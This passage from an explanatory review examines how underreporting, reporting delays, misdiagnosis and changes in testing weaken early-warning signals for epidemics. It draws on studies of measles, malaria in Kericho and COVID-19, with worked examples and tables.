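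Nowcasting estimates how many cases have occurred but are not yet in the count. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version that uses a table with a row for each date and a column for each length of delay. The older rows are complete, and the newest have gaps where reports are still to come. In the paper's example, the five dates for which both numbers are known have a total of 15 cases reported on the same day and 11 reported a day later, so a new date with four same-day reports should get about 4 × 11/15 = 2.9 more the next day. Filling all the gaps this way shows what share of cases usually arrives by each delay. If four cases are in and 40% have usually arrived by this point, the estimated final count is 4/0.4 = 10. To measure the uncertainty, the method repeats the calculation for earlier dates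 and compares the estimates with the counts that eventually came in.

Johnson and colleagues applied this to COVID-19 hospital admissions in Germany from November 2021 to April 2022. The estimates were consistently less biased than the raw counts, and the ranges meant to contain the final count 95% of the time did so 96% of the time. Delays averaged 3.7 days for children under five and 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. Applying the national delay pattern to the youngest group more than doubled the error, mainly because the estimates were too high.

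On the norovirus data, Mellor and colleagues' best nowcast was off by an average of 3.4 cases a day, compared with 7.7 for repeating the previous week's counts. But it assumes that reports are arriving as quickly as they did before. In the week ending January 14, 2024, unusually few cases had been reported on time, and both models that relied on the partial counts estimated too few cases. A model that ignored the partial counts and forecast from older data did not have this problem.

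Faster reporting can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Suppose a laboratory speeds up so that 60% of cases are reported in the time that 40% used to be. Ten cases will then produce six early reports, and a nowcast that still assumes 40% will estimate 6/0.4 = 15 cases. The change in reporting will again look like a rise in infections, until fewer late reports arrive than the nowcast predicted.

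Nowcasting also cannot find cases that nobody will ever report. If an agency eventually learns of 30% of infections, a perfect nowcast recovers only that 30%. Nowcast counts are unsuitable for calculating F, because scaling up a small count also scales up its chance variation. At R0 = 0.9, when two of an eventual five weekly reports have arrived on average, dividing each count by 0.4 would raise F from 1.87 to 2.17. It would be better to calculate F from the raw reports and leave out the incomplete weeks.

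### How much information is lost

A correction can remove bias without making the data any more informative. Parag, Donnelly and Zarebski, in *Quantifying the information in noisy epidemic curves*, worked out how much underreporting and delay reduce what a series of reports can reveal about the reproduction number. They used Fisher information, which sets a limit on how precise any unbiased estimate can be. The part that survives is equivalent to a single reporting probability:

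θ = (geometric mean of the reporting probabilities) × (geometric mean of the shares reported so far).

A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, so very low values pull it down sharply. If an agency reports half of all cases every week, the first factor is 0.5. If it alternates between 10% and 90%, the average is still 50% but the first factor is only 0.3. For a given average, constant reporting preserves the most information. If the agency reports half the cases every week for ten weeks, with the last four weeks delayed as in the earlier example, θ is about 0.39, which means the data are as informative as immediate reports of 39% of cases.

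The same measure can be used to compare case counts with death counts. Parag, Donnelly and Zarebski found that case counts were often more informative for COVID-19, even when reporting varied considerably. Some researchers prefer deaths because testing varied so much, but about 1% of infections were fatal, so even a perfect record of deaths is equivalent to a reporting probability of 1%. The study used estimates that 7% to 38% of infections were reported as cases. For Ebola, which killed roughly 70% of those infected in the estimates used, deaths were more informative as long as most were recorded.

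This framework assumes that the analyst knows the reporting probabilities and delays. Without any estimates of them, the analyst cannot determine the reproduction number, as the three researchers point out. For example, reports rise from 20 to 30 if infections rise from 100 to 150 and reporting stays at 20%, but also if infections stay at 100 and reporting rises from 20% to 30%.

Fitting a full transmission model can make better use of the data than a single indicator because it can combine the average count with how cases cluster. In 2017, Brett and colleagues proposed, alongside their warning indicators, a likelihood-based approach of this kind, which compares how probable the observed numbers are under different assumptions. O'Dea and colleagues instead used a model to convert a single indicator, the decay time, into a distance from the threshold, and showed how repeated estimates could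 track that distance over time. A slow drift in reporting can still distort these estimates.

Even known, constant underreporting delays the response once an epidemic is growing. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, showed that reports reach any given alarm level later than infections do, by

(1/r) · ln(1/ρ) + τ,

where r is the epidemic's growth rate and τ is the reporting delay. If infections double every week, a quarter are reported and reports take a week, the alarm comes three weeks late. In a declining epidemic the two effects pull in opposite directions. With infections halving every week, reports would fall below the level one week before infections did. In simulations of COVID-19, imperfect data delayed the best time to start a lockdown by two to four weeks but the best time to lift one by less than a week.

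The formula also shows that if the share of infections reported rose from a quarter to a half before the alarm, the alarm would come a week earlier, even though the epidemic was growing no faster.

### Measuring the reporting probability from outside

The most direct way to tell whether reporting or transmission has risen is to measure ρ using data other than the case reports. For a widespread disease, researchers can test the blood of randomly chosen people for antibodies. If 20% have been infected and reported cases equal 5% of the population, about a quarter of infections were reported. Repeating the survey shows whether that share has changed, though antibodies can fade and vaccination can also produce them.

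Such surveys work poorly for a disease below the epidemic threshold. In a population of one million with R0 = 0.9 and one imported case a week, about 520 people a year are infected. A survey of 10,000 people would include about five of them, but a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly identify about ten others as infected.

Test counts are available sooner and can help tell the two apart. If a clinic goes from 100 tests and two positives a week to 500 tests and ten positives, the share that is positive stays at 2%, which suggests that the clinic is finding more infections only because it is testing more. Ten positives from 100 tests would point to more infections. This reasoning depends on the clinic testing the same kinds of people, but an outbreak also brings in worried people who aren't infected, so the positive share can stay flat while infections rise. The figures are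 easier to interpret if selected clinics follow a fixed rule, such as testing every patient with a fever and a rash.

A second, independent list of cases gives a direct estimate of ρ. If hospital records identify 30 patients with the disease and 12 of them also appear in the official reports, the reporting probability is about 40%, with a standard error of nine percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a rise from 10% to 50%, but not from 40% to 50%. The estimate will probably be too high for the disease as a whole, because doctors are more likely to report seriously ill patients. Contact tracing provides a similar check, since investigators can see how many of the infections they find had already been reported.

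Brett and colleagues suggested in 2018 that agencies could also compare indicators calculated from different kinds of report, such as all suspected cases and only clinically confirmed ones. If confirmed cases rise while suspected cases stay level, doctors may be following up more of the suspected cases.

Data from outside the case counts are useful only if they track the same disease. When Mellor and colleagues added symptom data from England's online health advice service to one of their norovirus models, the model's average error roughly doubled, from 7.2 to 15.4 cases a day, possibly because other winter infections cause similar symptoms.

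With a good estimate of ρ, investigators could tell O'Dea and Drake's first two scenarios apart even from a single town's reports. Dividing the reports by ρ gives an average of ten cases a week at both the start and the end if only reporting improved, but an average that rises from two to ten if transmission increased. The average over a 52-week window is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about half its value at R0 = 0.9, but a fivefold rise would usually stand out. More imported cases could produce the same rise, so investigators would also need to know where each patient was infected.

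## Misdiagnosis and background illness in the case counts

Misdiagnosis can make a disease look more common than it is, because it adds people who never had the disease to the case counts. Measles counts can include such cases because rubella, parvovirus, dengue and chikungunya can also cause a fever and a rash. Dividing the counts by the reporting probability adjusts for missed cases but cannot remove these extra ones, because their number rises and falls with those other diseases.

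### Why a good test still lets in false cases

A diagnostic test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. Raising one often lowers the other. *Individual and population level uncertainty interact to determine the performance of outbreak surveillance systems* (Arnold, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an antibody test. If a laboratory lowers the antibody level that counts as positive, it detects more true cases, but more uninfected people also test positive.

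Suppose a district tests everyone who has a fever and a rash, using a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table shows the average results for three different weeks.

| Week | Measles cases | Other rashes | True positives | False positives | All positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 70 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Measles doubles | 20 | 70 | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Other rashes triple | 10 | 210 | 9 | 21 | 30 |

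In the ordinary week, 9 of the 16 positives are measles, which gives a positive predictive value of 56%. This value depends on how common measles is as well as on the test. With one measles case a week and the same 70 other rashes, it would fall to 11%. A disease below the epidemic threshold is usually rare, so early warning has to work when the positive predictive value is low.

In this example, a wave of other rashes also raises the count more than a doubling of measles does, so someone who saw only the last column would probably worry most about the week in which measles had not changed.

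The theory can treat false negatives as additional underreporting. If each infected person tests positive with probability 0.9, the reporting probability is multiplied by 0.9, so 45% reporting becomes about 40%. False positives, however, add a second series to the counts of real cases, and their effect depends on how that series behaves.

### Steady background and waves

The simplest case is a steady background, in which false positives arrive independently at a constant average rate. The next table adds an average of ten false positives a week to the earlier example of a disease with a one-week infectious period and one imported case a week. It uses O'Dea and Drake's formulas and assumes that every true case is counted.

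| Indicator | No false positives, R0 = 0.5 → 0.9 | Ten a week, R0 = 0.5 → 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 → 10 | 12 → 20 |
| Variance | 3.7 → 97 | 13.7 → 107 |
| Index of dispersion | 1.9 → 9.7 | 1.1 → 5.4 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.31 → 0.52 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.33 → 0.84 | 0.09 → 0.76 |

All five indicators still rise. The coefficient of variation becomes more useful because the false positives keep the mean from growing as fast as the standard deviation. The decay time also remains usable in theory, since independent false positives lower the autocorrelation by the same proportion at every lag.

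False positives distort the warning signals much more when they come in waves. Suppose they still average ten a week, but epidemics of another disease make their expected number vary with a standard deviation of ten. This adds 100 to the variance of the reports, slightly more than the increase from R0 = 0.5 to R0 = 0.9. If the expected number has a correlation of 0.9 from one week to the next, the autocorrelation of the reports at R0 = 0.5 is 0.80, and the disease looks close to the threshold. A wave can imitate an approaching epidemic if it starts late in the series, or hide a real one if it ends late.

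### Measles with a rubella-like background

In *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025), Arnold and Ferrari simulated measles in a population of 500,000. They ran 100 emerging series, in which the effective reproduction number reached 1, and 100 null series for comparison. They added other illnesses that cause a fever and a rash, which were on average either as common as measles or seven times as common. These background cases either stayed steady, drawn independently from a Poisson distribution, or came in waves from a simulated rubella-like disease. The diagnostic tests had equal sensitivity and specificity, between 80% and 100%.

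Each of the eight indicators is scored by how far its AUC is from 0.5, so the highest possible score is 0.5. With a 90% accurate test, the best indicator scored 0.22 to 0.23 when background illness was steady, even when the other illnesses were seven times as common as measles. When background illness came in large waves, no indicator scored above 0.05. With 100 series of each kind, a useless indicator's AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, so even the best score under large waves could be chance.

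This failure is not visible in the emerging series alone. With large waves and a 90% accurate test, the index of dispersion tended to rise in those series, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.47. Its AUC was 0.50, so it must have risen about as much in the null series. The mean tended to fall, with an average tau of −0.21, even though measles was approaching its threshold. The background waves probably followed a similar course in many of the simulations and drove the trends in both indicators.

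Arnold and Ferrari also turned the indicators into alerts. At each step, a program compared the indicator with the distribution of its own earlier values. It raised a flag if the indicator exceeded a chosen quantile, such as the 95th percentile, and issued an alert after a chosen number of flags in a row. Using a higher quantile and requiring more consecutive flags makes false alerts rarer but delays true ones.

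The next table shows the accuracy of these alerts. Accuracy here combines sensitivity (the share of emerging series with an alert) and specificity (the share of null series without one). A system that never issues an alert scores 0.50. The last four columns are for a test with 90% accuracy.

| Indicator | Perfect test | Steady, equal to measles | Steady, 7 times measles | Waves, equal to measles | Waves, 7 times measles |
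|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Variance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Autocovariance | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Index of dispersion | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Skewness | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Kurtosis | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

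Steady background illness did almost no harm, and it turned the coefficient of variation from a useless indicator into one of the best, as the simple model suggests it might. When background illness came in large waves, nearly every indicator failed, and the 90% accurate test led to few alerts in either kind of series. With small waves, the autocovariance gave about as many correct alerts as with a perfect test, but they came later, and there were more false alerts.

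Even with the perfect test, the best accuracy was only 0.72. A warning system could reach that figure by catching 72% of emerging series and raising false alerts in 28% of the null ones. At those rates, if one in 20 monitored regions were approaching the threshold, almost nine in ten alerts would be false.

These accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because Arnold and Ferrari chose the best quantile and number of flags for each scenario using the same simulations that they scored. If someone picked the best alarm level for an uninformative indicator after seeing 100 series of each kind, its accuracy on those series would average about 0.54 and would exceed 0.59 one time in 20. Tuning a second setting would raise it a little more. The 0.60 for the mean under large waves is therefore weak evidence of skill, especially since it is the best of eight. An agency would have to fix its settings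 in advance, and the best settings differed between scenarios.

How much this matters depends on the country. Arnold and Ferrari cite estimates that rubella is about nine times as common as measles in Guinea-Bissau, that the two are about equally common in Botswana, and that measles is 20 times as common as rubella in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A cheaper, less accurate test might work well in Congo, particularly if the savings paid for more testing. In Guinea-Bissau, a rubella epidemic could obscure the measles signal.

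### Why the scores are so much lower than in 2018

In the 2018 simulations, Brett and colleagues found AUCs close to 1 for the mean and the variance with as few as 5% of cases reported. Arnold and Ferrari's results were much worse, but misdiagnosis cannot explain the difference, because their results were modest even with a perfect test, which produces no false positives.

The different scores also explain little of it. If an indicator's values were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a best accuracy of 0.72 would correspond to an AUC of about 0.80, still far from 1.

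A more likely reason is that the studies used different comparison series. Brett and colleagues compared emerging diseases with one that never spread between people, whereas Arnold and Ferrari's comparison series contained measles transmission and therefore also had clusters. The emerging diseases differed as well. Measles that is already circulating among partly immune people presumably starts closer to the threshold than a disease with an R0 of 0, the starting value used in 2018, so its indicators have less room to rise.

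Arnold and Ferrari's 2025 analysis was also a harder test. Brett and colleagues used centred windows, which include later data, and judged the trend over a full 20 years. Arnold and Ferrari removed slow trends with a moving average of past counts, as a live system would have to, and their alerts had to come before the threshold was reached. They warn that removing trends imperfectly can create patterns unrelated to slowing down. Their population was also half as large, so chance had a larger effect.

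The two studies differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The comparison disease is probably not the whole explanation, because Brett and colleagues found similar patterns when both groups started at R0 = 0.5.

### Outbreaks that have already begun

Waves of other illnesses also interfere with much simpler alarms. Arnold and colleagues simulated a system that sounds an alarm when the seven-day average of positive tests crosses a fixed level. It was meant to detect measles outbreaks already under way, which they defined as at least 30 consecutive days with five or more cases a day and at least 500 cases in total. Such an outbreak is a much larger signal than the slight change in fluctuations that a warning indicator has to detect.

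Each scenario had 100 simulated series of 100 years each. Alarm accuracy was the average of the share of outbreaks that triggered an alarm and the share of alarms that coincided with an outbreak. When background illness was steady, alarm accuracy was about 90% whether the diagnostic test was 85%, 90% or 100% accurate. When background illness came in waves and was at least four times as common as measles, alarm accuracy was 93% with the perfect test and 80% or less with the others.

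More testing could not make up for imperfect tests, because it produced more false positives as well as more true ones. In the worst cases, the system using these tests was permanently on alert. Delays did far less damage than errors, and a perfect test whose results took 14 days lost only about three percentage points of accuracy, although its alarms came later.

Arnold and colleagues suggest that countries could use rapid tests when there is little background illness and switch to laboratory tests during a suspected rubella outbreak. Countries could also retest the positives. In the earlier example, a second 90% accurate test would reduce the ordinary week's count from 16 to 8.8, of which 8.1 would be measles. In the week when other rashes tripled, it would reduce the count from 30 to 10.2. Retesting works only if the two tests make independent errors, and it would fail if the same antibodies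 caused false positives in both.

Switching tests, though, abruptly changes the number of false positives, which shifts the warning indicators. To correct for this, an agency would need to keep the raw results of both tests and recalculate the whole series in one consistent way.

### Random disturbances in the disease itself

Arnold and Ferrari varied the noise that other illnesses add to the count. Olajide and colleagues instead varied the noise in transmission and recovery, and divided infected people into those who see a doctor and those who do not. They assumed that 80% see a doctor soon after infection. Some of the others do so later, which brings the total to about 86% by the stated rates. That is high compared with the 45% estimated for measles in the United States. In their equations, only the people who report infect anyone else, so a chain of transmission cannot continue unreported.

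Olajide and colleagues generated 300 series for each of three kinds of noise: disturbances of a fixed size, disturbances proportional to the number of people in each group, and the randomness of individual births, infections and recoveries (demographic noise). For each series, an algorithm found when the average number of infected people jumped. If the jump came after the threshold R0 = 1, they compared two stretches of equal length, one ending at the threshold and the other at the jump.

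The table shows how often each indicator rose over these stretches among people who reported their illness.

| Noise | Autocorrelation, up to R0 = 1 | Autocorrelation, up to the jump | Variance, up to R0 = 1 | Variance, up to the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, weak | 45% | 59% | 42% | 100% |
| Fixed size, strong | 58% | 71% | 58% | 81% |
| Proportional, weak | 48% | 62% | 26% | 100% |
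| Proportional, strong | 51% | 49% | 28% | 95% |
| Demographic | 46% | 55% | 48% | 69% |

The variance performed clearly better than the autocorrelation under strong proportional noise, rising before the jump in 95% of series, compared with 49% for the autocorrelation. With strong noise of a fixed size, the two had similar AUCs. The demographic results come from only about 90 series, because in the other 70% the jump came before R0 reached 1.

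The variance, however, mostly detected infections that were already growing, so these results do not show that it warns of the threshold. Before the threshold, it rose in 26% to 58% of the series in the table. Olajide and colleagues counted a rise in the variance before R0 reached 1 as a false positive because no outbreak had happened yet, so an indicator that worked exactly as the theory of slowing down predicts would fail by their standard.

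The speed at which the simulated disease approaches the epidemic threshold, an R0 of 1, probably explains why. R0 rises from about 0.11 to 1 in 14.5 days, while a reported infection lasts 42 days if the patient does not die first. The disease passes the threshold before most of the first patients have recovered, which is too soon for slower recovery from chance rises in cases to become visible. The simulation also produced 200 values per simulated day, far more than any agency collects. The daily death rate of 0.01428 appears to be an error, because it implies an average lifespan of 70 days, where 70 years would be normal.

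Olajide and colleagues also simulated social-media posts as a possible substitute for missing reports. Everyone in the model can post about the disease, including healthy people, so there are posts even when nobody is infected. Both indicators were close to useless when calculated from the number of posts. The highest AUC was about 0.62, for the autocorrelation under demographic noise. Results were similar when only reporting patients wrote new posts.

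The number of posts was more informative than its fluctuations. With weak noise of a fixed size, the number of posts jumped before the number of reporting patients in every series, but with strong noise this happened in only 42% of series. Real posts would probably be harder to use, because one news story can set off thousands of them. Records of AI incidents drawn from the media have the same problem.

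### Classifiers trained on noisy simulations

Some researchers train a computer program on noisy simulated outbreaks instead of choosing indicators by hand. In *An early warning indicator trained on stochastic disease-spreading models with different noises*, Chakraborty, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on SIR simulations with the same three kinds of noise that Olajide and colleagues used. Such a network detects short patterns in a series and the order in which they occur, and uses them to classify the series as approaching a threshold or not.

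Gao, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Early detection of disease outbreaks and non-outbreaks using incidence data*, trained 32 simpler classifiers on summary statistics of 400 time steps. Every one had an AUC above 0.99 on simulations that were similar to the training data but held back from training. The AUC stayed above 0.97 with 100 time steps of data that ended 30 steps before the threshold, but dropped to about 0.7 for some short stretches that ended much earlier.

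Modest changes to the data can reduce this performance to barely better than guessing. Miry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction*, cut random lengths from the beginning and end of each simulated series, since nobody knows in advance when an outbreak will come and early records are often missing. The accuracy of Chakraborty and colleagues' earlier network fell from 97–99.5%, depending on the kind of noise, to 54–56%. Miry and colleagues trained their own network on series with such cuts and on simulations of many other systems that pass through a similar threshold, and its accuracy stayed at about 99%. On a different disease model, its AUC was about 0.99, compared with 0.69 for the earlier network, although that test used only 20 series.

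Scores fell again on real data. Miry and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.73 on influenza in the United Kingdom and 0.43 on COVID-19 in Edmonton, Canada. In their tests, the older network scored 0.41 and 0.59, respectively. Gao and colleagues report 0.71 for the older network on COVID-19 in Edmonton, and an AUC of 1 for their own two best classifiers. Their Edmonton test had only 14 series. Even if seven belonged to each class, the AUC of a classifier that was guessing would have a standard error of about 0.16, so 0.43, 0.59 and 0.71 are all compatible with no skill.

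Only two of the 32 classifiers had consistently high accuracy on all four sets of real data. Both used five standard warning indicators and logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, much as Brett and Rohani's classifier does. But Gao and colleagues picked these two as the best because they did well on these data, so their scores are not an independent test. Three of the four sets also contained only outbreaks or only non-outbreaks. Across those three sets, the outbreaks were all COVID-19 and the non-outbreaks were all SARS in Hong Kong, so a classifier could succeed by distinguishing the two diseases.

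The data preparation raises further doubts. The classifiers were trained on the number of people infected at a given time but applied to counts of new cases, whose variance can move in the opposite direction. For Singapore, Gao and colleagues spread weekly totals evenly over seven days, which creates day-to-day correlations unrelated to transmission. To test the effect of underreporting, they multiplied the COVID-19 counts by five and found little change in accuracy. This is unsurprising, because multiplying the counts does not change their autocorrelation, skewness or coefficient of variation, whereas missing four cases in five would have changed all three.

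None of these training sets includes false positives from patients with another illness. Random disturbances in transmission are a poor substitute, since a rubella epidemic can last for months and has its own threshold. A classifier that responds to rising, slowly varying counts might correctly detect a rubella epidemic but wrongly attribute it to measles. Brett and Rohani did at least train their classifier with reporting errors. A fairer test for the newer programs would add waves of false positives to both the emerging and the stable series, as Arnold and Ferrari did.

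## What real surveillance records show

A real surveillance record rarely includes the true number of infections, so researchers can seldom measure directly how much imperfect data weaken a warning. But they can process the same record in several ways and see whether an indicator changes. Brett and colleagues did this in 2018 with the weekly measles reports that preceded an outbreak in California. They calculated the variance of the reports in a moving window of about two years, then combined the reports into two-week and four-week totals and calculated it again.

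Grouping the weekly counts into longer periods changed both the variance and its trend, measured by Kendall's tau, because the variance of a longer total also depends on how strongly counts in neighbouring weeks are correlated. Missed cases cannot explain the difference, because all three versions of the data contain the same reports. US agencies record an estimated 45% of measles cases, but any effect of the missed cases was already present in the weekly counts.

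Chance also affects the variance estimate more for four-week totals, because a full window held only 25 of them, compared with 103 weekly counts. If the counts were independent and followed a bell curve, the standard error of the variance would be about 14% of its value for the weekly counts and 29% for the four-week totals. Measles counts are clustered and lopsided, so the real errors are probably larger. One outbreak in one state is too little evidence to tell how often regrouping changes a trend, but an analyst who tries several groupings and keeps the steepest trend will raise too many alarms.

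### Malaria on two Kenyan tea plantations

*Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya* (Harris, Hay and Drake, 2020) tested ten indicators on monthly malaria cases from 1965 to 2002. The cases came from a company hospital that served two fairly isolated tea plantations and examined blood smears from patients with suspected malaria. The drug chloroquine kept malaria in check for decades, but resistant parasites gradually spread, and in April 1993 cases reached about two and a half times the previous monthly high.

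Harris and colleagues studied the period from December 1981, when chloroquine still worked fully, to April 1993. They removed the long-term trend from the counts and calculated each indicator over the latest 40 months. They then shuffled the months 10,000 times and repeated the analysis to find out how easily chance could produce the same trends. The p-value is the share of shuffled series with a stronger upward trend than the real one.

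| Indicator | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Autocovariance | 0.890 | 0.008 |
| Variance | 0.791 | 0.039 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.739 | 0.064 |
| Decay time | 0.739 | 0.033 |
| Index of dispersion | 0.709 | 0.063 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.537 | 0.168 |
| First differenced variance | 0.461 | 0.153 |
| Skewness | 0.145 | 0.415 |
| Kurtosis | −0.017 | 0.505 |

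Nine of the ten indicators rose, but over the whole period only three had a p-value below 0.05. Harris and colleagues also recalculated the p-values every month for the last 96 months, as a health agency might. Half of the indicators had a p-value below 0.05 at some point. The p-value for the first differenced variance fell below 0.05 about 65 months before the outbreak but soon rose again. The p-value for the autocovariance fell below 0.05 15 months before, and the one for the variance only four months before.

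The analysis tested ten related indicators every month for eight years without correcting for the number of tests, so some low p-values could easily have arisen by chance. Shuffling the data also removes all correlation between months. Even under stable transmission, neighbouring months would resemble each other, so the indicators would drift more than they do in shuffled data. The published p-values are therefore probably too low.

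The table also shows that a high tau can arise by chance. The mean had the highest possible tau, but so did about 16% of the shuffled series. The autocorrelation and the decay time had the same tau, because the decay time is calculated from the autocorrelation, but only the decay time had a p-value below 0.05. This is probably because the formula sets the decay time to zero whenever the autocorrelation is negative. Negative autocorrelation is common in shuffled data, so strong upward trends in the decay time are probably rarer there.

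Harris and colleagues argue that errors in the counts are unlikely to have followed a trend, because the population eligible for care stayed constant. This is a reasonable argument against changes in hospital access, but reporting could have changed in other ways. For example, drug resistance could have increased the number of reports per infection, because a patient whose treatment fails may return and be recorded twice.

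The Kericho data show that the predicted trends can appear in ordinary monthly hospital records before a resurgence. But they come from a single site chosen after its outbreak, so they cannot show how often the same trends appear where malaria stays under control. It is also uncertain how much warning the trends gave. Harris and colleagues treated the month of the outbreak as the month of the transition, but the reproduction number may have passed 1 earlier. If so, the signal from the variance may have come after the threshold was crossed.

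### Measles in four cities in Niger

*Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* (Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues, 2022) avoids this uncertainty about dates by testing the indicators on simulations, where the reproduction number is known at every moment. The simulations came from transmission models fitted to weekly measles reports from Agadez, Maradi, Niamey and Zinder between 1995 and 2005.

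The models gave each city a constant reporting probability, estimated from the data, with negative binomial noise around it. Such an estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the disease and the population. If nearly every unvaccinated child eventually catches measles, infections over many years roughly equal unvaccinated births, and dividing reported cases by that number gives the reporting probability. Tredennick and colleagues assumed that 70% of children were vaccinated. If the true figure were 60%, there would be a third more unvaccinated children, and by this reasoning the estimated reporting probability would be a quarter lower.

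The fitted models accounted for 55% of the variation in weekly reports in Agadez and 89% in Maradi when predicting one week ahead. To simulate re-emergence, Tredennick and colleagues started with few susceptible people, as after a large outbreak, and let births replenish them. They took the period up to the end of the year in which the reproduction number reached 1 and split it in half. The AUC was the chance that an indicator had a higher value in a randomly chosen second half than in a randomly chosen first half.

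For re-emergence, the mean, variance, index of dispersion, autocovariance and lag-1 autocorrelation mostly had AUCs above 0.5, often near 1. The skewness, kurtosis and coefficient of variation performed poorly in every city. The indicators did worse at anticipating elimination, which the researchers simulated by gradually raising vaccination. Only the mean, variance and autocovariance were reliable, and their AUCs were below 0.5 because all three fell. The lag-1 autocorrelation gave little warning of elimination.

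These scores provide little evidence of how the indicators perform when reporting is erratic or drifts. The reporting probability never changed, and Tredennick and colleagues describe the series they tested as "expected cases", so it is unclear how much reporting noise the series contained. The second half could also include several months after the reproduction number had reached 1.

The amount of warning depended on the size of the last outbreak. When that outbreak left very few people susceptible, the reproduction number took years to recover and the indicators had plenty of data. When half the starting number were still susceptible, the AUCs were already low in most cities. In further simulations, large outbreaks cut the number of susceptible people to below half its starting level every time in Niamey, but only 26% of the time in Zinder, 21% in Maradi and 0.9% in Agadez. So even with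 constant reporting, the indicators would often have had too little time to work in the last three cities.

### COVID-19 and changes in testing

Daily COVID-19 counts rise and fall with the working week. Simpson, Lauren and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects*, note that such swings often reflect laboratory capacity, access to testing and people's preferences about when to get tested.

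This weekly pattern can look like slowing down. If cases are unrelated and average 100 a day, with 110 expected reports on each weekday and 75 on each weekend day, the pattern alone gives the daily counts a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.21. With the same pattern, the autocorrelation would be only 0.06 at ten cases a day and 0.29 at 1,000. It is lower at small counts because chance scatter hides most of the pattern. The autocorrelation would therefore rise as case numbers grew, even if chance clusters were taking no longer to fade.

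O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, analysed raw daily counts from more than 20 countries without removing such patterns. Their combined indicator added up the standard deviation, autocorrelation and skewness, each measured against its own past values, and gave a warning when the total was unusually high on two consecutive days. It missed about 28% of waves, compared with 37% for the standard deviation alone and 53% for the autocorrelation. On average, all the indicators they tried missed 62% of first waves, 27% of second waves and 22% of third waves.

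These figures exclude false alarms. O'Brien and Clements also used the same reported cases to identify both the waves and the warnings, so a rapid expansion of testing could have produced both a wave and the warning before it. They acknowledge that testing effort changes over time, but chose raw counts because these are the most widely available data.

In 2025, Looker and colleagues prepared the British data more carefully. They replaced daily counts with seven-day sums, which cancel a regular weekly pattern. To keep the case definition consistent, they used only infections confirmed by PCR, a laboratory test that accounted for almost all reported tests at the time. They then subtracted the regional average from each local area's case rate and calculated the variance of what remained over seven days.

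Before the Christmas 2020 peak, the variance gave a signal in 271 of 315 local areas (86%). It does not seem to have given early warning in any area of the change in March 2021, when the reproduction number also crossed 1. At a peak, the reproduction number falls to 1 from above, so the Christmas result is not evidence about emergence, in which the number rises to 1 from below. Longer windows produced fewer and later signals in the three areas that Looker and colleagues examined in detail, so the success also depended on how they processed the data.

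Subtracting a regional average does not remove the effect of a change in testing. Suppose two areas of equal size report 80 and 120 cases, each 20 from their average. If testing then detects twice the share of infections in both areas, they report 160 and 240 cases, each 40 from their average. The variance between them is four times as large, although the number of infections has not changed.

Hospital records provide a partial check because they depend less on community testing. Looker and colleagues examined three peaks in each of seven English regions. The variance between local areas' case rates anticipated all 21 peaks, while the variance in new hospital admissions anticipated 18 and that in the number of patients in hospital anticipated 17. This agreement makes it less likely that changes in community testing caused all the signals. Hospital figures have their own distortions, since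 a full hospital may admit fewer people or discharge them sooner.

### When a record stops

Low case counts can lead an agency to stop publishing the data needed for early warning. Brett and colleagues note that the CDC dropped mumps from its weekly report in 2002 and restored it only after large outbreaks, notably in the Midwest in 2006.

Doctors may keep reporting a disease after it is dropped from a published report, but anyone who relied on the weekly report would have lost the counts from the years before the outbreaks, when any slowing down would have occurred. Such gaps are especially harmful because they tend to begin when a disease seems to be under control. In the worked example with one imported case a week, an R0 of 0.5 produces an average of only two cases a week, even though transmission is already halfway to the threshold.

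After a disease is restored to the report, the warning takes time to return. A two-year window like the one used for California would take two years to refill. If an analyst treated the missing weeks as zeros, the mean and variance would jump when publication resumed, which would look like a sudden approach to the threshold.

### Why a warning failed

According to the systematic review *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, these warnings require suitable data and external conditions that change slowly. Both were often missing for COVID-19, so it is difficult to explain why some warnings failed.

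Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, calculated ten indicators for each of 27 European countries from data preceding the second wave. Of the 270 trends, 22 rose significantly and 61 fell significantly, although in theory nearly all should have risen. The first wave was still fading when the reproduction number began to climb again, so the indicators mainly tracked the end of the old wave. The variance and autocorrelation also fell at first in simulations where every infection was reported without delay, so incomplete data are not needed to explain the failure.

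The data may still have had an effect, because Dablander and colleagues did not account for changes in testing. More testing would normally raise the mean and variance, so it is unlikely to have caused the falls, but less testing could have contributed to them. Either change could also shift the estimated date on which the reproduction number passed 1. If the share of infections reported grew by 2% a day and each infection took five days to cause the next, the estimated reproduction number would be about 10% too high, so a true value of 0.95 would appear to be 1.05.

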